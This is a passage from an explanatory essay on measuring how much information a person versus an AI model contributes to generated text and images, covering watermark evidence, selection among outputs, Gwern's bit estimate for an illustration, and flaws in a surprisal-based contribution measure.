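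That result is inconclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others, which broke a condition of the planned analysis. An open model without a watermark also varied by 59 points on a similar test. Better evidence came in November. By then, Anthropic had added both comparison models to its list of marked models. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 12 points to 47, in a pattern much like Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour. Still, even if thousands of responses suggest that a model has a watermark, a reader can't determine from them whether a particular essay contains it.

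### What a mark of origin tells the key holder

The watermark applies only to words that the model chooses. When Claude proofreads a person's text, nearly all the words remain the person's, so according to Anthropic there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detectable. A translation by Claude does carry the watermark because Claude chose every word, although the content came from someone else. The key holder therefore learns something about where the wording came from but very little about who supplied the content.

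Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that a missing mark doesn't show that Claude wasn't involved. The passage may be too short, for example, or someone may have paraphrased it. Anthropic currently offers its detector only to selected groups, including regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. With it, they may find evidence of Claude's involvement in word choices that the sister can only treat as random.

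### What a sender adds by choosing an output

A sender can make random variation carry content without a key by running a prompt several times and forwarding the output she likes best. An output with probability p appears among N draws with probability at most Np. Her choice can make that output at most N times as likely, so it adds at most log₂ N bits.

Suppose the woman runs her Portugal prompt eight times and sends Évora if it appears, because she remembers that her sister once studied Roman history. The model names Évora with probability 1/8 on each run. The chance that it appears at least once in eight runs is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 0.66, so the surprisal of Évora falls from 3 bits to 0.61. The other 2.39 bits, out of a possible 3, come from what she knows about her sister.

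A sender who selects among a model's outputs can add less when the outputs are alike. If the model produces the same coffee joke eight times, her choice adds nothing. Post-training that makes a model's outputs less varied therefore limits what senders can express by selecting among them.

Selection also adds information slowly. Adding 10 bits in a single step would take choosing one output from 1,024. Ten rounds of choosing between two outputs, with each round starting from the previous winner, can also add up to 10 bits but need only 20 outputs.

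### The bits in one illustration

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the essayist Gwern estimates how much information went into an illustration made with the image generator Midjourney. The illustration shows an eye in a jar and accompanies the quotation "The Great Work goes on" on a page of Gwern's website.

| What Gwern did | Estimated bits |
|---|---|
| Rated over 9,000 earlier images, so that the generator adapted to Gwern's taste | Under 13 |
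| Chose a reference image for the style, from perhaps 1,000 | Under 9 |
| Wrote a prompt of about 40 characters | Under 20 |
| Picked the best of four images, in 5 to 10 rounds | Under 20 |
| Erased about a ninth of the image and had it redrawn | Under 2.1 |
| Chose between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |
| Total | Under 65 |

Gwern calls all these figures upper bounds because many of the choices were predictable, but some aren't strictly upper bounds. Choosing one of 1,000 styles can take 10 bits. The 13-bit figure is for picking one item out of 9,000, but 9,000 separate ratings could carry far more information about someone's taste, and nobody knows how much of that information affected this picture. The total is best read as a rough estimate.

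By the same estimate, a typical blog illustration, the first result from a prompt of one to three words, contains less than 10 bits from its maker. Gwern's picture contains over six times as much but took perhaps 100 times the effort. Much of that effort went into rejecting or repairing images with obvious faults. Gwern estimates that this wasted about 25 bits of selecting and editing, and a better generator would have made many of those choices unnecessary. So some of the bits a person adds don't express what the person wanted to say.

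The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a viewer gets out of the picture. An image of a happy dog may contain thousands of small details that nobody could predict exactly, and storing them takes many bits. But once a viewer has guessed the prompt, looking at one detail doesn't help predict the others. Gwern argues that the details in a good picture are connected, so examining some of them makes the rest easier to understand. The difference between these two kinds of picture is similar to the difference between a generator's random-looking output and data with high epiplexity.

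Gwern's jar refers to a character in the Japanese series *Fullmetal Alchemist*, an artificial being that escapes from its flask and destroys cities. Through that character, the jar also refers to researchers who build artificial intelligence. Gwern admits that few viewers will make all these connections, but thinks they can sense that there is more to find. To test this, Gwern proposes showing people versions from different stages of the work and asking which they prefer. Gwern predicts that ratings would rise with the bits added, but reports no results.

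### When a measure sees only the prompt and the output

Xie and colleagues measure human contribution by comparing an output's surprisal with and without the prompt. This measure can't detect whether the person selected the output from several. Suppose the answer "Évora" has a surprisal of 16 bits without the woman's prompt and 3 bits with it. Her share is then 13/16, or 81%, whether she forwarded the first answer or chose it from eight. Counting the selection would raise her share to 96%. A watermark can't reveal the selection either, because all eight answers carry it.

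Editing the output can lower the measured human contribution when it should raise it. Suppose the woman replaces "Évora" with "Tomar", a town she remembers from her own travels. If the model would have named Tomar only once in 1,024 tries with her prompt, and the town's surprisal without the prompt is also 16 bits, the human contribution falls from 81% to 38%. The formula counts the 10 bits that the prompt doesn't explain as the machine's random variation, although she chose the town herself. The less likely the model was to produce her correction, the less credit she gets for it.

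Deletions are even harder to see. Specifying which sentence to remove from a text of 20 takes up to 4.3 bits, but removing the one false sentence may matter more to the reader than anything else in the message. The measure is applied only to the shorter text, which the model might easily have written by itself. Someone with a record of the discarded outputs and the edits could include these steps in the calculation, but readers rarely receive such a record. If the woman checks every sentence and finds nothing to change, the prompt and the output are exactly the same as if she had forwarded the text unread.
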